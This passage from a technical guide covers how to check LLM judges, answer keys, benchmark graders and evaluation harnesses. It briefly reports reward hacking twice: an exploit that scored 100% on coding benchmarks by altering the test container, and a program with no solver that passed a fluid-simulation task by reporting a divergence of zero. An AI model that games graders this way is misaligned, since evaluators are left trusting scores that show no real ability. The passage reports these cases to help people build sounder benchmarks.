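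A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the ranking of judges from harshest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56).

The study compared five pairs of older and newer judge models on the Portuguese essays, and the average score shifted in all five by more than chance would explain.

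| Change of judge | Shift in average score (scale 0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts. In an analysis that was not pre-registered, Sunkavalli also simulated a monitor that has both versions score the same 20 essays and compares the results with a paired t-test. It detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

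Several of the study's hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli had expected that adjusting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges did swap places, but the largest swap was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce swaps of up to 0.107. The test could not have detected a real swap much smaller than that, so it doesn't show that severity never affects the choice of judge. Sunkavalli also hypothesised that a new version of a judge could change in severity while its agreement with people stayed the same, but agreement changed as well in four of the five comparisons. The planned test of halo, a rater's tendency to let an overall impression colour the sub-scores, suggested that judges had more of it than trained people. A check on the same essays and traits suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open.

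Once a team has measured a judge's severity, it can correct the judge's scores by that amount. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from 100 essays with human scores, and subtracting it reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Most of the gain came from the first 10 essays. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't remove. For example, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets, but did the opposite in another.

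Subtracting a constant made Nova Lite's pass or fail decisions more accurate, but about a quarter were still wrong by the reference scores. With a pass mark of 600, it wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays before the adjustment and 10% after. The share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%.

### Why repeated calls do not make a judge accurate

Teams often run a judge several times on the same output and average the scores. The average of k calls has an expected squared error of roughly

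(constant bias)² + disagreement about particular outputs + random variation / k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. In Sunkavalli's data, a judge's repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three calls reduces to 25. But the average of three calls from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was typically 243 points away from the human score. If its random variation is close to the panel's average, an unlimited number of calls would reduce this only to about 242. The judge's constant harshness, which repeated calls don't reduce, accounts for 60% of its squared error.

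Nine of the twelve judges reached the study's threshold for a reproducible score with a single call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the judge, but changed severity by no more than 9 points. Consistency also did little to make the judges accurate. The best judge came closer to the human scores than the two trained markers came to each other on only one of the four English essay sets.

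### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

When a judge gives pass or fail verdicts, its sensitivity and specificity are enough to correct a pass rate. Let q be the measured rate and p the true one. Collecting the terms in p turns the identity from the first section into

q = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

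For the judge in the table, q is 0.625, so p = (0.625 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.525 / 0.75 = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge has graded n outputs without human labels, and that the labelled set contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs. Apart from small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

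[ q(1 − q)/n + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ ] / J²

With 1,000 unlabelled outputs and the 200 labels in the table, the result is 70% with a 95% margin of 7.5 points. The raw rate of 62.5% has a margin of only 3 points, but its interval excludes the true value. Grading more outputs with the judge helps little. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 6.3 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

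The 200 human labels alone would give 70% with a margin of 6.4 points. In this example, a team that has a random sample of labels for the model under test gains nothing from running the judge and applying the correction. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected rate had a smaller variance than the rate from human labels alone. The correction is most useful when a team reuses one set of labels for many later evaluations.

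Reusing labels is only safe if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs. Suppose the team measured a sensitivity of 0.85, but the judge passes 95% of the correct answers from a new model that also has a true rate of 70%. The raw rate is 69.5%, which is almost right, and the correction turns it into 79.3%. The correction divides by J, so a mismatch causes a larger error when the judge is worse. With a J of 0.09, as one judge had on Gemma 3's biology answers, an error of one point in the measured rate becomes about eleven points in the corrected one.

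Comparisons between similar models are especially easy to get wrong. On the mathematics questions in Fiedler's study, the same two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the judges' J did not clearly differ between them. But correcting both models' scores with error rates from one shared set of labels put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting J for each, with intervals. If J is low or differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

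The formula can also give an impossible result, such as a negative pass rate when the specificity is 0.90 but the judge passes only 8% of the outputs. This may be due to sampling error, or the error rates may no longer apply.

### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction uses the human labels only to learn how the judge errs, and ignores what they reveal about the model's pass rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both. It starts from many cheap predictions, here the judge's verdicts, and shifts their average by the gap between people and predictions on a small labelled sample:

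estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled outputs + (people's rate − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

In the table, people pass 70% of the outputs and the judge passes 62.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. If the judge passes 60% of 1,000 further outputs from the same model, adding the gap gives an estimated human pass rate of 67.5%. This method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it works for scores on a scale too.

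If the judge is poor, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes that by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The data determine λ, which moves towards zero as the judge's verdicts become less informative. For the table and 1,000 further outputs, the best λ is about 0.56, which changes the estimate in the example to 68.6%.

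Suppose now that the judge passes 62.5% of the 1,000 further outputs, the same rate as in the labelled sample. The formulas then give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 62.5% | ±3.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Error-rate correction | 70% | ±7.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±5.8 points |
| PPI++ | 70% | ±4.8 points |

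Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using only 10% of the votes in each comparison (40 to 50 votes) as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole scale, with the error-rate correction.

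That advantage depends on having labels from the model under test. Suppose the judge has the error rates in the table, but the labelled outputs come from a model that is right 95% of the time. The judge passes 81.25% of them, which is 13.75 points too low. If the model under test is right 70% of the time, the judge passes 62.5% of its outputs, and adding the 13.75 points gives 76.25%. The error-rate correction would still return 70%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. With fresh labels for each model, PPI++ is the better choice. With an older set of labels, only the error-rate correction can work, and then only if the judge has the same error rates on the new model's answers as on the old one's.

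### Inserting known errors into good answers

Comparing a judge with human labels tests it only on the errors in the labeled sample, and a dangerous error may be too rare to appear there. A tester can create such errors, much as Du and colleagues did with faulty kernels. The tester takes a good answer, makes one fact in it wrong, and has the judge score both versions. The judge should give the changed version a lower score.

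*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three medical benchmarks that grade answers with rubrics. One language model wrote the original answers, and another inserted a single error from one of 13 types, such as a wrong dose or a treatment unsafe for the patient. Software checked that the rest of the answer had not changed, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's diagnosis or care. Each benchmark's grader then scored both versions using that benchmark's rubric.

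The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two versions. HealthBench had the highest share, at 0.60, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. On HealthBench, the original won a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics missed most often.

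The main cause was incomplete rubrics. A grader that follows a list of criteria has no basis for deducting points for a wrong dose if no criterion mentions the dose. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check specific facts, and ties on hard-to-spot errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. When they tried other grader models on HealthBench, ties remained the most common outcome. A judge could therefore agree closely with people on every criterion and still miss serious errors, so labellers should also give a verdict on the whole answer.

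Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped. It caught 91% of fabricated evidence, for instance, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially recent ones. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results, using 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

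The tester should also check for false alarms by making harmless edits, such as rewording a sentence, and confirming that the score stays the same. Otherwise, a judge that marks down every edited answer would get a high detection rate even if it could not recognize errors.

### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state that they assume either people don't disagree or the team has a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Errors in the labels make a judge look worse than it is. If 70% of the outputs are correct and the labellers mislabel a random 5% of all outputs, a perfect judge will have a measured sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of only 0.89.

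The team should therefore compare the labellers with each other before it compares the judge with them. For the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the correlations between the two trained markers' scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. The best judges' correlations with one of the markers ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, much closer to the human figures than to a perfect 1.

Disagreement can also be a sign that the question was badly posed. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether the inserted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of answers, and they agreed on 69% of them. Most of the disagreement came from four types of error, including fabricated evidence and overconfidence, which can mislead a patient without changing the treatment. Without those four types, agreement rose to 84%. The reviewers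 may well have agreed that a fabricated study is a fault, but they were asked only whether it would change the diagnosis or treatment.

How to resolve a disagreement between labellers depends on its cause. If one labeller misread the answer, a third expert who hasn't seen the judge's verdict can decide the label. If the labellers interpreted the rubric differently, the team should clarify its wording, since the judge uses the same rubric, and have people relabel the affected outputs. Some disagreements will remain because experts hold different views. The team should keep both labels for those outputs and report how many there are. Dropping them would remove some of the hardest cases and make the judge look better than it is.

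The team can then calculate the model's pass rate under each expert's labels. If the rate is 70% under one expert's labels and 62% under the other's, correcting for the judge's errors cannot remove the difference. The team has to choose one standard and write it into the rubric, or report both figures.

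## Finding errors in answer keys and hidden tests

When two experts label the same answer differently, the team knows to review the label. An answer key has only one entry per question, so no such disagreement exposes a wrong entry, and the grader applies the error to every model. The hidden tests of a coding benchmark have the same weakness. A grader can pass every check described so far and still compare outputs with a wrong expected result.

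Running the reference solution won't reveal an error in the grading script if the reference solution shares it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The task's instruction tells the agent to analyse `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The grading script compares the agent's output with the reference solution's, so an agent that follows the instruction is likely to fail, while the reference solution passes because its output is compared with itself.

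To find an error in an answer key or hidden test, a team needs information that doesn't come from the task's author. It can look for questions on which several models agree with each other but not with the key, or have experts read the outputs that failed. It can also have a language model check a task's files against each other, or run solutions already known to be right or wrong through the real grader.

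### Models that agree against the key

The easiest way to search for errors is to take stored answers from several models, list the questions on which all the models chose the same answer and the key has a different one, and send the list to an expert.

```python
suspects = [q for q in questions
            if len({answers[m][q] for m in models}) == 1
            and answers[models[0]][q] != key[q]]
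```

Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder searched MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, for wrong answer keys in a preprint of December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose a different option from the models.

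One question was about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The flags were reliable, but the search missed most of the known errors. Experts had earlier corrected 85 of these keys for MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated edition of part of the benchmark, and only 34 of the 85 were among the disputed questions. On the other 51, or 60%, the twelve models did not jointly contradict the key. If the search also caught 40% of the errors that the experts had missed, its 29 new finds would imply about 72 such errors, with more than 40 still undiscovered. This estimate is rough, since errors that experts missed may also be harder for models to detect.

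A model can also hide an error in the answer key by giving the same wrong answer as the key, and one such model is enough to keep the question off a list of those that every model failed. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. Models sometimes matched the key on the faulty questions, and the paper suggests that they may have memorised the benchmark during training.

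When many models choose the same "wrong" answer, that is much stronger evidence of an error in the answer key than when they all merely fail the question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, that all 37 tested models got wrong. The key was right for most of these. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

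### Shared mistakes

The main objection to this search is that models trained on much the same text make the same mistakes, so the answers of twelve models are not twelve independent pieces of evidence. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this with three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with each Claude model more often than expected by chance, though for one of the three the excess could be due to luck.

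Models make some of the same mistakes because they share a habit. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer to each of six science questions, and the grader marked all six answers wrong. Two were correct but formatted differently from the key, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". The other four were real errors. On one chemistry question, all four models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, but the key gave it per gram.

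These studies probably overstate how often models share mistakes, because they use the key to decide which answers are wrong. When the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* found 134 MMStar questions on which all usable answers were the same and differed from the key, but the answers alone can't show how many of those keys are wrong.

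The value of a flag depends on the difficulty of the benchmark. Let e be the share of wrong keys. Let a be the probability that all models unite on a different answer when the key is wrong, and b the probability that they do so when it is right. Then

share of flagged questions with a wrong key = e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and that we flag a question when the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Suppose also that this flags 40% of the wrong keys, as it did for the errors that MMLU-Redux had corrected. On an easy benchmark, where the models agree on the same wrong answer for only 0.1% of the correctly keyed questions, 95% of the flags are real errors. On a hard benchmark, where they do so for 5% of those questions, only 30% of the flags are real errors.

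Shared mistakes become much more common as medical questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question and checked those on which all eight agreed. According to the answer key, 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and 79.0% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. The eight answers seem to come from repeated runs of one model. Eight different models would probably share fewer mistakes, but they should also share more of them on harder questions.

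Agreement among the models only determines which answer keys an expert should check, so the list can save the expert time even if the models are wrong about some of the flagged questions. Yue and Vance's experts had to look at 69 questions instead of 5,406.

*From Small to Large* (2026) shows how to keep such a check from simply confirming the models' answers. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical questions, including 107 that all twelve tested models had missed and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve had solved. The auditor was not told which group a question belonged to or what any model had answered, and it had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

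On 94 of the 107 missed questions, at least eight models had chosen the same answer, and 59 of these questions stayed flagged. On the other 35, the models had probably shared a mistake. The auditor is also a language model and may make the same mistake, so a human expert should check the flags against the source literature. *Unanimously Wrong* offers some support for using outside evidence. When the models saw retrieved documents that argued against their unanimous answer, they gave up 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Instructing them to play devil's advocate without any documents changed none of 746 answers.

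Many flags have causes other than a wrong key. *ASTERISM* (2026) reports a grader that rejected the correct title of a cited work because the model used a straight apostrophe and the key used a curly one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) inspected 27 questions on which every text-generating model it tested disagreed with the reference about which of two answers was better. Some labels were plainly wrong. In other cases, both answers were correct and differed only in layout, so the label reflected a personal preference. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious science questions by hand and found independent evidence that the key was wrong for one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

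Ambiguous questions are easier to find by looking for disagreement between models. *From Small to Large* also audited 445 questions on which the four leading models gave different answers, and 60 flags survived. Only four of these were for wrong keys and two for outdated keys. Another 39 were for questions that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and 15 were for questions where another answer was equally defensible.

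Errors in the answer key have little effect on the ranking when all models give the same answer. Yue and Vance's twelve models all correctly answered 61 questions that the key marked wrong, which lowered each model's score by the same 1.1 percentage points. Likewise, when *From Small to Large* removed its 125 flagged questions, every model gained two to three points and the order stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. Errors that affect models differently can matter much more, and on a benchmark that most models have nearly solved, a few bad questions can decide the order. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, after the faulty questions were corrected.

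### Expert review of failed outputs

Free-form outputs, such as programs and databases, are rarely identical, so a script has few matching answers to count. Experts can instead read each failed output and decide whether the model or the benchmark was at fault.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini et al., 2026) reviews a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. The agents extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse, and transform it into a set of tables, and the grader compares each column with the answer key. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 46 of the 203 tables correctly (22.66%). The paper examines the 660 columns that did not match the key in the 81 tasks where the agent had produced tables.

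For each column, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a database query that reproduced the expected values exactly, and it found one for 630 columns. Such a query shows what the key's author assumed, and an engineer can then judge whether the task description called for that assumption. No sensible reading of the task reproduced the values in the other 30 columns, which suggests that the key was wrong. An engineer read all the reports and assigned each column to a category. Three other people classified a random sample of 50 columns, and their agreement on who was at fault had a kappa of 0.85.

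The benchmark was at fault in 33.0% of the mismatched columns, and 82.7% of the tasks had at least one such column. The second figure is higher because a task contains many columns and is counted if even one is faulty. Zanoli and colleagues changed the grader to accept equivalent formats and removed 30 columns, which raised the same agent's score to 32.51%. With these corrections, 20 of the 157 failed tables passed. They left ambiguous descriptions unchanged because they thought a good agent should be able to handle ambiguity, so the score still depends partly on whether the agent guesses what the author meant.

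### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

In SWE-Bench Pro, a model must add a feature or fix a fault in a real software project, and hidden tests from the project's history check whether it succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter analyzed each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the tasks.

Two reviews of those 286 tasks followed. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the tests and searched the project's files several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and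 withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

| Fault | What happens in grading |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the prompt does not mention, and reject working solutions |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that the prompt omits and that a developer could not reasonably infer |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the feature, and incomplete fixes pass |
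| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a contradiction in a task from the OpenLibrary project. The task description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail. The project's own code passes because the benchmark takes both the reference solution and the tests from the same project history.

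The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. If each task counts under only one main fault, leaving out these tasks lowers the engineers' total to about 25% and the agents' to about 23%, which removes most of the difference between them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar result, with 15–24% of the tasks judged unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. Reviewers thus seem to agree fairly well on which tasks reject good work, and less on which ones accept bad work.

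OpenAI's count may be too low, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no deeper review. A broken task is easy to miss if models pass it. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587 of 731. If the engineers were right that only 482 tasks are sound, that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of these passes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* suggests another explanation, which is that models that saw a problem in training know details that its tests require but its prompt omits.

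Before it audited SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's models, did not solve consistently. Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling* reports that OpenAI found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the 500.

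The 16% is a minimum, because it assumes that the other 362 tasks have no faults. If 10% of them were faulty, the total would be about 24%. Tests that reject working code are probably rarer among tasks that o3 solved consistently, but tests that accept incomplete code may be more common. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 26 tasks in the same benchmark whose tests accepted wrong patches. Depending on the overlap with the 82, the two audits together found between 82 and 108 faulty tasks. All 500 tasks had passed a screening in which 93 developers reviewed 1,699 candidates and the organisers discarded 68.3%.

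### Automated auditors

The faults in these coding benchmarks are often contradictions between files. A reviewer who reads only the instruction or only the tests won't see them, and reading everything takes a person a long time. Tu and colleagues' tool, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single prompt and asks it to check each against the others. The model reports every suspected defect with the supporting lines of code, a severity rating and a confidence score, and an expert decides whether the defect is real.

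BenchGuard found twelve defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. Nine subject experts had missed them when reviewing the tasks before release. One task asked for a list of drugs written as SMILES strings, a notation for a molecule's structure, but the grading script searched the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Tu and colleagues attribute such errors to authors who focus on their own solution and forget that others can't see its assumptions. They report that the confirmed defects change how often agents solve the tasks.

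The tool found all twelve defects itself, so they can't be used to estimate what share of errors it catches. A better test used 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. Together, five models exactly identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and auditing all 50 tasks cost less than $15. The models also reported problems that the experts had not listed. Some of these were never confirmed or rejected, so the false alarm rate remains unknown, and a team should also budget for an expert's time to check such reports.

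An auditor that reads only the files will miss faults that appear when the code runs. For example, a tolerance may look reasonable until a correct answer fails because its rows are in a different order. With agents' programs and grading logs added to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 identified eleven of the twelve defects instead of ten, but the results on BIXBench were mixed. An auditor also has trouble with a task whose files are consistent with each other but wrong, for example because the author misunderstood the science. It can then rely only on the model's knowledge, which brings back the problem of shared mistakes.

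### Running counterexamples against the real grader

A wrong solution that passes a test proves that the test is too weak. Zhang and colleagues built wrong solutions to test four benchmarks because they needed official verdicts they could trust. They started from the reference solution and damaged it. For a coding task, they submitted the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch without one of the lines it adds. For a customer-service task from τ²-bench, they used an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. For command-line tasks, they cut the reference script short or corrupted one of its output files.

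They then ran these submissions through the official grader and kept only tasks where the grader accepted the reference, gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs, and accepted some submissions while rejecting others. In some benchmarks, they also used mutation testing, deleting one check from the grader and looking for a submission whose verdict changed.

Whenever the grader's verdict differed from the intended one, a person decided which was right, since a missing line may not change what the program does. If the submission was wrong, Zhang and colleagues counted the pass as a defect in the grader. They report such defects in the official graders of six benchmarks. They also cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. It worked because the graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could alter.

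Damaged reference solutions are good for finding tests that check too little, but they can't reveal tests that are too strict, because they all follow the reference author's approach. To find those, the team needs a solution that is meant to be correct, written by someone who has seen only the task description. If that solution fails, either it or the oracle is wrong, and comparing them shows which.

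Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, propose a related check for tasks that prescribe a numerical method. They run the prescribed method to see whether it can reach the passing threshold. A reference solution that uses a more accurate method would pass even if the prescribed method could not.

### Why most audits find false fails

Liu and colleagues built ReviveBench, a benchmark in which agents restore old scientific software or write new programs from public specifications. While building and auditing it, they logged 28 defects in their own graders. The graders rejected correct work in 24 cases and accepted wrong work in two. In 27 of the 28 cases, they had first blamed the model.

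False fails may far outnumber false passes in these numbers only because people investigate surprising failures but usually don't investigate passes. If the choice of outputs determines what an audit finds, audits of failures should find false fails, and audits that start from wrong outputs should find false passes.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions that all twelve models failed | 63 wrong keys, 61 of which failed a correct answer from every model |
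| ELT-Bench | Columns that the grader had failed | False fails only |
| KernelBench | Deliberately faulty programs | False passes only |
| τ-bench | All 4,320 runs | 1,244 false passes and no false fails |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Instructions, tests and attempts | Both |

The results fit this explanation. The audits of ELT-Bench and KernelBench could each have found only one kind of error. An expert who read only τ-bench's failed runs would have missed all the false passes that Chen's replay corrected.

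Some graders may still reject correct work more often than they accept incorrect work. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write graders and tested these on both right and wrong submissions. Most errors by the graders that ran were rejections of correct work, and this can't be the result of examining only failed submissions. An author with one solution in mind may well write tests that fit it too closely. But these were new graders written by agents, and the KernelBench and τ-bench results show that official graders can accept a lot of incorrect work.

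One of the false passes in ReviveBench shows why someone has to read passes as well. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. The grader checked a number called the divergence, which should be close to zero in a valid simulation, but took that number from the program's own report. A 134-line program with no simulation in it could pass by copying formulas from the task description and reporting a divergence of zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the task can't show whether a model can write a fluid solver, and recommend that graders recompute every such number from the submitted results.

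An audit of failures alone can never lower a score, however many incorrect runs the grader passed. Suppose a grader passes 600 of 1,000 runs. Experts read 100 random fails and find that 20 were correct, which suggests 80 false fails among the 400. Correcting only for these would raise the score from 60% to 68%. The experts then read 100 random passes and find that five were wrong, which suggests 30 false passes among the 600. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a score of 65%, with a 95% margin of about 4 points.

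Finding no false passes in a small sample is weak evidence that there are none. If 100 random passes are all correct, the true share of false passes could still be as high as about 3%. With 30 passes, it could be as high as about 10%. A team can find more false passes by also reading suspicious ones, such as unusually short solutions to hard tasks, but it should leave those out of the estimate.

A benchmark's developers can look for false passes and false fails before release. For *FrontierPhysics*, a benchmark of research tasks, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) had each task's author run the task at least three times with leading agents. A reviewer from a related field then read the records of these runs for both kinds of error. A common fault was an unjustified numerical tolerance so tight that agents with a correct physical model failed.

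## Checking that each run was graded and recorded correctly

Even with a sound grader and a correct answer key, a run's score can be wrong if the harness never calls the grader or records its verdict incorrectly. Tests before use can miss these faults, because the faults often depend on how a particular agent behaves. They are also seldom obvious from the results. In many harnesses, every run starts with a score of zero, which the grader's verdict later replaces. If the grader never runs, the zero stays and looks the same as a zero the grader gave.

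### Runs that the grader never reached

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes its shared harness, which covers nine benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. The HAL team ran the same models on the airline tasks with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its loop. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to τ-bench, and HAL's own Generalist scaffold is meant for any benchmark.

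*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recomputed some of HAL's results from the files HAL had published, without running any agent. On the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist agent scored 13 points lower than the Tool-Calling agent across the nine models that HAL had run with both. It looked as if being general-purpose made an agent much worse on a specialised benchmark.

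The gap came from how the Generalist ended its conversations. τ-bench runs its grader only when a session formally ends, either when the agent uses a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist often sent the customer one last message and exited. The customer usually sent no stop marker in reply, so the session never ended and the harness stored a zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, so the agent had not run out of steps.

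Liu replayed the agent's own tool calls from the logs and applied the benchmark's usual rule to every episode. The Generalist's pass rate on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which eliminated the 13-point gap between them. The Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, but most of the remaining gaps are too small to confirm with so few runs.

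Most of the added passes are weak evidence of skill because they come from tasks that require no change to the database, and τ-bench passes those tasks whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. The comparison between the scaffolds is still fair, because Tool-Calling had already benefited from the same rule. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 newly passed episodes the agent had made the required change itself. Liu also tested the replay on episodes that the grader had scored. The replay reproduced 97% of the grader's verdicts for Tool-Calling and 84% for the Generalist. Nearly all the Generalist mismatches were episodes that the grader had passed and the replay failed, so the 43% may be slightly too low.

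Leaving out the ungraded episodes would have introduced a different error, because episodes that end in a transfer are not a random sample of the agent's work. A score of 30% with 51% of episodes graded means that about 59% of the graded episodes passed, well above the 43% that Liu found for all episodes.

A harness can avoid the false zero by starting with no score at all.

```python
score = None              # not 0
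if session_has_ended(env):
    score = grade(env)
```

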